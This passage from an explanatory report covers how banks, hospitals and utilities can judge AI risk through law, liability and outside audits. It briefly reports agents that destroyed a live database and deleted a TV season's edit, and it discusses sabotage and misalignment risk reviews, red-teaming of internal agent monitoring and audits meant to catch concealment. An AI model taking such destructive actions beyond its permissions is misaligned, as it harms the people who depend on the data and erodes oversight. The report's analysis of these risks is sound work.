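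In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, which a developer had given unrestricted permissions, mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only some of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, in Russian). In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

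Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products to prevent such damage. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the count without knowing how many agents were in use.

The same causes could easily arise in a utility. Control-room staff often train on a simulator that looks like the live system, and an agent with access to both could mistake one for the other. An engineer's files may contain passwords for controllers, just as PocketOS's code contained a key. A utility should therefore search for every password and connection the agent could reach, including those the agent has no reason to use. The consequences could be worse than in an office, because a backup can restore a controller's settings but can't repair a burnt-out transformer.

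### Limits, protection and manual control

Engineers usually address these risks with several layers of defence. The controller can reject any setpoint outside a fixed range, whatever justification comes with it. An independent protection system can shut down the equipment if the limits fail. Staff can disconnect the model and run the plant by hand. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a step in which software simulates the model's proposal and checks the result before any command takes effect. If no safe plan is found in time, the safety system takes over.

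These layers can hide how much a model has changed the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant's ordinary controls go seriously wrong once a year, staff fail to correct the problem one time in ten, and the protection fails one time in 1,000. The protection then has to act once in ten years, and an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If a model causes ten serious problems a year, and staff who have come to rely on it miss half of them, the protection has to act five times a year. Accidents then happen about once in 200 years, even though the protection system is unchanged. The company should therefore count how often its protection acts before and after it introduces a model.

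Shutting down is also not always safe. A chemical plant can usually stop and lose only production, but a grid operator that disconnects its lines causes a blackout, and a water utility that stops its pumps may leave a hospital without water. A company that provides an essential service has to decide in advance what reduced service it can keep running without the model.

Manual control may be the weakest layer of protection. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the skills they need to run systems manually.

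A company may lose access to its model even when nothing is wrong at the plant. The internet connection can fail, the developer can retire a version, or the developer's safety monitoring can stop a task partway through, as OpenAI warned with Astra. The company can prepare by regularly switching the model off during a quiet period and having each shift run the plant without it. If staff can run the plant this way for only two days, the company needs a conventional control system that it can bring back within that time.

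## Who is responsible in law?

An applicant who wants to challenge a loan refusal usually has to start with the lender, because the lender made the decision. The law is less clear about when the integrator or the model's developer must share the responsibility. The EU has given each company in the chain its own duties, but most don't apply until December 2027. In the United States, the answer depends on the state, the type of decision and a pending lawsuit about job applications.

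### Duties along the chain in the EU

The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The integrator that sells the loan product is therefore the "provider" of a high-risk system, and the lender is its deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

Under Article 53, the developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and must keep that documentation up to date. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The documentation has to cover matters such as the model's intended tasks and usage policy, but not how often the model misreads a payslip. The developer owes it only to companies that build systems, so a lender that buys a finished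 product has to ask the integrator.

The integrator has the heaviest duties. It must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, write instructions for the lender and design the product so that people can oversee it. After the sale, the integrator must monitor how the product performs and correct or withdraw it if it no longer meets the requirements.

An integrator can't do all this without the developer's help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, therefore extended Article 25 to suppliers of AI models. The developer and the integrator will have to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

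Article 26 requires the lender to follow the integrator's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and tell applicants that it uses the system. The lender must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the integrator and the authorities.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. They have to describe who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if it goes wrong. The duty covers public hospitals and other public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. The article exempts systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure.

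A utility first has to work out whether its system is high-risk. Under the amended Act, software used only to improve efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Even a program that schedules a water utility's pumps to save electricity probably falls within the rules if a bad schedule could endanger people.

### How a lender can become a provider

A deployer can take on the integrator's duties without intending to. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, this can happen when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A bank that builds its own loan tool on a general-purpose model and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start.

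Of the changes that make a company a provider under the AI Act, a change of purpose is the easiest to miss. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes a provider, even though it has not changed the chatbot. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if its staff rank the applicants themselves and use the chatbot to summarise CVs. A lender whose loan officers paste bank statements into a general assistant faces the same uncertainty. CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose could turn many ordinary users into providers.

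When a deployer becomes a provider in one of these ways, the original provider must cooperate by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender that ignored such a restriction could have all the duties of a provider without any right to this help.

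A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An integrator might replace the model inside its product with a newer one. CERRE thinks that whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such a change. An integrator therefore has a reason to describe future updates broadly there, so that it can make more of them without a new assessment.

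Even a planned update to one system can make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The supplier of the first system updates it to make the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The update probably isn't a substantial modification of either system. The Act doesn't make clear who should have checked the two together, and CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act.

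### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties for credit assessment are among those postponed.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
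| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that need outside assessment under EU product law, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 |

A triage tool may be both a listed use and a medical device. If it is both, a hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier of the two dates. The postponement covers Articles 25 to 27, so the written agreements between developers and integrators are not yet compulsory either.

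Systems already on the market will come under the high-risk rules only after a significant change in their design. This exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities. A loan product launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years, while an identical product launched by a new competitor a month later would have to comply. Replacing the model might end the exemption, which gives an integrator a reason to keep an old model.

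### Compensation in Europe

The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't give people a right to compensation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and sometimes also from the maker of a defective component. A patient harmed by a faulty triage tool might therefore have a claim against both the integrator and the developer. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so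 someone who had to take a more expensive loan couldn't claim under it.

That applicant may have a stronger claim under data protection law. An income figure that a model has misread is inaccurate personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules, including the rule on accuracy. The applicant would still have to prove that the wrong figure caused the loss.

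### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

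Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including those on loans, jobs, housing and healthcare. It mostly exempts hospitals and medical devices, and doesn't list infrastructure. It covers a model that recommends whether to approve a loan, but may not cover one that only summarises the file for a loan officer, even though a wrong figure in the summary could decide the outcome.

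Colorado's law counts a company that sells the decision-making product as a "developer", so the integrator is a developer. The integrator must give the lender instructions and a description of the product's known limitations. It must also notify the lender, within a reasonable time, of any update that it knows or should know is likely to affect the product's results. Publishing release notes is enough only if the integrator tells each customer about them directly.

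The company that trained the model may have no such duties. The law covers the maker of a component only if the maker designed, marketed or contracted for it to be used in this kind of product, and exempts a maker that doesn't actually know about the use. This protects developers from responsibility for uses they could not foresee, but it also gives them a reason not to find out how their models are used.

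The lender must tell applicants that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain the technology's role. A refused applicant can ask the lender to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not default to the system's output, a stricter requirement than in most usage policies.

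Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says that until 2030 the state must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before suing. People can still sue for discrimination under existing state law, and a court must then divide the fault between the integrator and the lender. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own part in unlawful discrimination.

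California's privacy regulator requires businesses to give notice, explanations and, in many cases, a way to opt out when technology fully or substantially replaces human judgment in an important decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply if a person with the authority to change the outcome properly reviews the output. California's privacy law also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which excludes much of the data in a typical loan application.

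Another California law may matter more in a lawsuit. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove their case.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on whether a supplier can be liable alongside its customers concerns hiring. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

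Workday compared itself to a company that teaches people to use Excel and is then blamed for their accounts, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*. The judge, Rita Lin, seemed troubled by the argument's implications. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that she asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a supplier knew that its tool rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college, but the employers didn't know.

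In July 2024, the judge let the case against Workday continue. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't recruit candidates, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court later allowed notice to be sent to other applicants over 40 who might join the age claim. In June 2026, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary, it also allowed claims that the software used signs that could be linked to disability, such as gaps in employment.

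These rulings only allow the claims to proceed. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated, and a higher court could reject the agent theory. An integrator whose product picks out applicants for a lender to refuse is in much the same position as Workday. The theory fits less well for the developer of a model that reads payslips inside that product, because the developer is further from the decision. Lending also has its own discrimination statute, so a court hearing a lending case would not have to follow a ruling about employment.

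### What the federal bills would change

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that under this bill third parties could sue AI developers more easily. Another congressional proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

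The SAFE AI Act's liability rule most obviously fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems. It is less clear whether a misread payslip is an "action" against an applicant. The applicant is a third party to the developer's contract, and nobody intended the mistake, but the lender took the action that caused the harm. If Congress wants the rule to cover ordinary business errors, it will need to say so.

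Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a federal regulator for the most advanced models. Like the SAFE AI Act, they would leave stronger state laws in place. None of these proposals is law, so a lender can't yet rely on any of them to recover its losses.

### An update that nobody noticed

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model, and the integrator's loan product switches to it automatically. The new version reads most documents better but often misreads handwritten payslips. As in the earlier example, a lender receives 500,000 applications a year, and its wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 4% of applications. Nobody notices for three months. In that time the lender wrongly refuses 2,500 extra people, who lose $5,000 each, or $12.5 million in total.

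The lender could have noticed within weeks that it was refusing more applicants. If it normally refuses 30%, the rate has risen to 32%. With about 9,600 applications a week, chance would typically move the weekly rate by only half a percentage point, so a lasting two-point rise should stand out unless the mix of applicants has also changed.

A lender with 5,000 applications a year would have found the change much harder to detect, because even over three months, chance would typically move its refusal rate by 1.3 points. An integrator with a hundred such customers could have detected it by combining their results, if its contracts let it collect them. The developer would never have seen the refusals, but it could have found the fault by testing both versions on the same payslips.

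| Company | What it could have known | Duty in Colorado from January 2027 | Duty in the EU from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the new version reads handwriting worse | Possibly notice of the update, if it supplied the model for such decisions and knew of this use | Keep its documentation current and provide the help it agreed in writing |
| Integrator | Which version each customer uses, and perhaps their combined refusal rate | Notify the lender of the update if it should have known that results would change | Monitor the product, correct the fault and decide whether the update needs a new assessment |
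| Lender | Its own refusal rate and the original payslips | Explain refusals, correct wrong data and offer human review | Monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk |

In the United States, many of the 2,500 applicants may be unable to recover anything. Lenders have no general duty to approve people who would repay. A refusal letter that cites low income gives the lender's actual reason, even though the income figure was wrong. Under Colorado's law, an applicant could ask for a correction and a new decision, but would still lose the house if someone else had already bought it.

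The applicants' position improves if the errors fell mainly on one ethnic group, because they could then bring a discrimination claim against the lender and, in Colorado, perhaps the integrator. Suppose the court awards $1 million and finds the lender 70% at fault and the integrator 30%. If the integrator is bankrupt, the applicants could lose its $300,000 share, because the new law doesn't itself make each company liable for the whole amount, though other state law might.

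The lender can try to recover its own losses, such as the profit on 2,500 good loans and any compensation it paid. It has the best chance against the integrator, particularly if their contract promised notice of updates. If the lender has a contract with the developer, it can claim under that too, but a standard liability cap of a year's fees, or $250,000 in the earlier example, might limit recovery to a small part of the loss.

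### Should the deployer or the developer be liable?

The argument for making the deployer liable is that it knows and controls its own process and profits from the loans. If developers had to pay for every customer's mistake, they might ban credit and medical uses, or charge careful lenders more to cover the careless ones. Such bans are plausible because the EU already lets a supplier avoid some duties by forbidding high-risk use.

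Supporters of greater developer liability point out that only the developer can inspect and change the model. One correction could prevent the same error at hundreds of lenders, including small ones that would never detect it in their own figures. A developer that pays nothing for such errors also has less reason to test for them before an update. Small customers can't easily create that incentive by contract because they have to accept the developer's standard terms.

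Schnurr argues in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. In the update case, that would make different companies responsible for different failures. The developer could have tested the new version on handwriting at the lowest cost, the integrator could have warned its customers, and the lender could have monitored its refusals. A court can divide fault this way only if it can find out what each company knew, so records of versions, tests and warnings are very important.

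Applicants can't be expected to work out which company failed. It would be fairer to let them claim from the lender, which could then recover a share from its suppliers. That would work poorly under current contracts, because a cap on a supplier's liability can leave the lender paying for a fault it couldn't have found. A rule that lifted the cap when a supplier knew of a harmful change and didn't give notice would address this without making developers liable for every loan decision.

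## What can an independent assessment establish?

When a seller tells a bank or hospital that outsiders have assessed its AI, the buyer needs to know what was assessed. The outsiders may have tested the developer's model, checked how the developer applies its own safety framework, audited how a company manages its AI, or examined the process in which a deployer uses the model. A good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

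| What outsiders assess | Who usually does it | Usual access | What a deployer can conclude from a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Government institutes and nonprofits such as METR | Days or weeks with the model, sometimes with its safeguards removed | The assessors did not find certain dangerous abilities or weaknesses in that version |
| The developer's use of its framework | A reviewer the developer selects | Internal reports, records and answers from staff | The developer followed its own procedures, or a reviewer found its risk assessment sound |
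| An organisation's management system | A certification body | Policies, records and interviews | The organisation has working procedures for managing AI risks |
| The deployed process | Specialist testers, insurers, health bodies and researchers | The deployer's data, software and staff | The process worked well on the cases tested, at that place and time |

### Testing the model

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and tries to get past their safeguards, often before release. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does similar work within the Commerce Department. Both have relied largely on developers' voluntary cooperation.

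Such tests can find serious faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had also given the UK institute versions of its models that rarely refuse, which made it easier to look for weaknesses in the other safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites the two institutes' work as evidence that outsiders find problems that developers then fix before release.

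Assessors can prove that a flaw exists by demonstrating it, but if they find none, they may have needed more time or better access. The UK institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe, so a bank can't treat its involvement as approval.

It is also becoming harder to show what a model can't do. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A small amount of extra information from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

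METR depended more on the developer when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It mainly used background information on earlier models and evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR worked without payment, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR can interpret a developer's figures far better than most customers could, but ten business days is too short to check them fully.

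Both assessments covered whether the model could automate AI research. A hospital that fully accepted METR's conclusion would learn nothing from it about how well the model ranks patients.

### How Anthropic's external reviews work

Anthropic's framework provides for two kinds of outside review. One examines the company's regular Risk Reports on the danger from its models. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in early December 2026, requires this review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

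A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding. Anthropic therefore has considerable control over when the duty applies.

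Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report when thezvi (2026) argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should at least do so next time.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience testing for dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships with its staff also disqualify them. Anthropic wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, so it rules out teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

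The reviewers receive an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are reasonable. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

The other is the yearly third-party check on whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments, such as publishing Risk Reports on schedule. The check does not cover outcomes, so Anthropic could pass by publishing every report on time, even if one badly underestimated a risk.

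### What METR found in the Risk Reports

METR has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and it has since reviewed sections of two full Risk Reports.

| Published | What METR reviewed | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
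| October 2025 | Pilot report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus other material |
| March 2026 | Report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, plus other material |
| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February Risk Report | A private supplement, earlier material and answers to questions |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August Risk Report | Only the internal version of the report |
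| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |

An outsider can check whether the evidence supports a developer's conclusion. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

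Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

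Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Five had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's correction. Someone who read only the Risk Report could not have discovered that an answer was missing.

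METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later discovered that some of its platforms for collecting contractors' feedback on its models had run without the usual biological weapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". A customer who had heard only that METR reviewed the Risk Report might have assumed METR had checked this area too.

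METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. It disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, considering it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR published this view in November, 16 weeks after that date. A bank that had started using one of those models in July would have received the second opinion in its fourth month of use.

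### Who sees the evidence, and who pays?

The terms of METR's work have changed quickly. METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces a newer arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

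Better access can make an assessment stronger but harder for readers to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. But it thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust its judgment about which interpretation was right.

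Deep access also let Rein and Kaufman (2026) find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, as they report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

Assessors who work with several developers can also compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. A reviewer hired by one company might not recognise a weakness that all four share.

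Funding is a harder problem. In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and that no system for funding them has been settled. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

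Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may benefit if customers trust the models it evaluates. A deployer should know about this interest, though it doesn't make Accenture's findings wrong. An unpaid assessor can also depend on a developer, because it needs the developer to invite it back. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

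The investment could at least increase the number of people able to do the work. Earlier in 2026, Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic could help create external review organisations by committing to work with them.

### A proposal for graded audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence their work supports, using four "AI Assurance Levels". The levels differ mainly in how much auditors can see and how much they have to trust what the developer tells them.

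| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks; use of the model and a limited amount of internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are harder to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness; a selective choice of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
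| 3, high | Years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major training runs the developer did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, the researchers considered only level 1 achievable. They recommended it as a minimum for the most capable models generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 would need new technology, such as tamper-evident records of how a company uses its computers. METR's recent access at Anthropic seems to go beyond level 1, but level 2 also involves checks such as repeating some of the developer's own tests.

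Much of the uncertainty at level 2 comes from sampling. If a developer skipped its release procedure for one of 20 model versions, auditors who examined five versions chosen at random would have a 75% chance of missing that one.

The proposed audits would cover more than most safety frameworks do. Brundage and colleagues include harm from unreliable performance, such as false medical information, alongside misuse and security. A deployer could therefore learn something about the risk of ordinary errors as well as the risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

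They do not propose auditing companies that only use or integrate a developer's models. The proposal might cover an integrator that greatly extends a model's abilities, for instance by connecting it to tools. For high-risk uses, they expect deployers to need separate assessments suited to their sector. They also argue that outsiders can't fully trust an audit of a deployer unless someone has audited the underlying model.

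A deployer's own set-up is one reason for a separate assessment. The researchers warn of "configuration drift", in which a model stays the same but its instructions, filters, data sources or tools change. An auditor might test a model that can only read documents, while a bank gives the same model permission to edit customers' accounts. The auditor's result could be correct for the read-only set-up but mislead the bank about its own.

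Updates can also make audit findings misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state the model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade after an important change. Experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. A lender that stays on a fixed version could rely on a finding for longer than one whose integrator updates the model automatically, if the surrounding filters and instructions also stay the same.

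Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. A large developer can easily afford this, and thousands of customers could use the results. Finding enough auditors may be harder. The researchers doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with developers, so they favour private auditors under public oversight.

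Brundage also leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to support a staff of 14. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm that could gain from wider auditing, and employees of leading AI companies.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A supplier may offer a deployer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that the supplier manages AI responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Developers, integrators and deployers can all apply for certification. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

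The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, train its staff and monitor the results. It also has to audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard lists controls, such as recording where data came from, and an organisation may leave one out if it documents a reason.

An organisation seeking certification to an ISO standard pays a separate certification body, since ISO does not issue certificates itself. The body's auditors first read the organisation's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. National accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, which gives the certifiers some reason to be strict with the clients who pay them.

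The certificate doesn't cover how well any model performs. A lender that wrongly refuses 2% of applicants could obtain one if it had measured the rate, decided it was acceptable and recorded who decided, while a competitor with a rate of 1% and no records would fail. The certificate is still useful evidence that someone at the lender is responsible for noticing if the rate rises to 4%.

A buyer should also check what a certificate covers, because an organisation can have just part of its business certified. An integrator's certificate might cover the team that builds its transcription service but not the one that builds its triage tool. The buyer can ask for the certificate's scope and for the document that lists which controls the organisation applied.

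### Certifying the deployed process

Few outsiders assess the whole process in which a bank or hospital uses a model. To do so, they need the deployer's records, its exact instructions to the model, and a chance to see how staff respond to the output. Outside researchers did part of such an assessment when they tested Epic's sepsis model on hospitals' own patients.

Newer schemes mostly certify a product before it reaches the deployer. In 2025, the AI Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that requires outside testing at least every three months for problems such as data leaks, harmful output and invented facts. The company links certification to insurance against losses that an agent causes. Updates can make test results out of date, and frequent testing only partly solves this because an agent can still change the day after a test.

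An insurer has a financial reason to assess carefully because it may have to pay for the damage if it misses a fault, whereas a certifier may lose only some of its reputation. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether, so a deployer should check its existing policy.

But an insurer pays only when its customer has a loss the policy covers. Many of the applicants a lender wrongly refuses would have no legal claim, so the insurer might see almost no losses and charge the lender a low premium. Insurance is a better guide to safety where the victims can easily claim, as when an agent deletes a client's data.

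In healthcare, assurance bodies have begun to assess hospitals as well as products. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on using AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The two organisations advised hospitals to oversee their AI tools, assess them for bias, monitor their quality and report safety problems. They also planned a voluntary certification based on the guidance. URAC, another accreditor, introduced a programme in 2025 with separate tracks for companies that develop healthcare AI and organisations that use it.

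Like ISO/IEC 42001, these schemes mainly examine how an organisation oversees its tools. A certified hospital should have someone who tracks the emergencies the triage tool misses, but a patient can't infer from the certificate how many there are.

The Coalition for Health AI also proposed a network of assurance laboratories that would test products on data from several health systems. Such a laboratory could find faults the seller had missed, especially those affecting groups of patients who were rare in the seller's data. In 2024, some members of Congress objected that large companies and hospitals in the coalition might judge their smaller competitors. Even a neutral laboratory would struggle to reproduce the working conditions of a particular emergency department.

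An outside team could assess that department directly, but the cost would deter many smaller deployers. The lender in the earlier example pays $250,000 a year in model fees, less than the estimated price of a level 1 audit. The team would also need people who understand medicine or lending as well as statistics and software. Small hospitals that use the same product could share one team, which would reuse its methods at each site. The team would still need each hospital's records, and would have to return after a model update or a change in staffing.

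## Can a developer's own assessment serve as assurance?

Most deployers will never pay for an outside assessment, so they have to decide how far to rely on the developer's own. A developer's test results can be good evidence about a model, especially if customers can repeat the tests or the results are unfavorable to the developer. A developer's claim to have followed its own safety framework is weaker evidence, because the developer writes the framework, interprets it and can change it.

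### The case for trusting the developer

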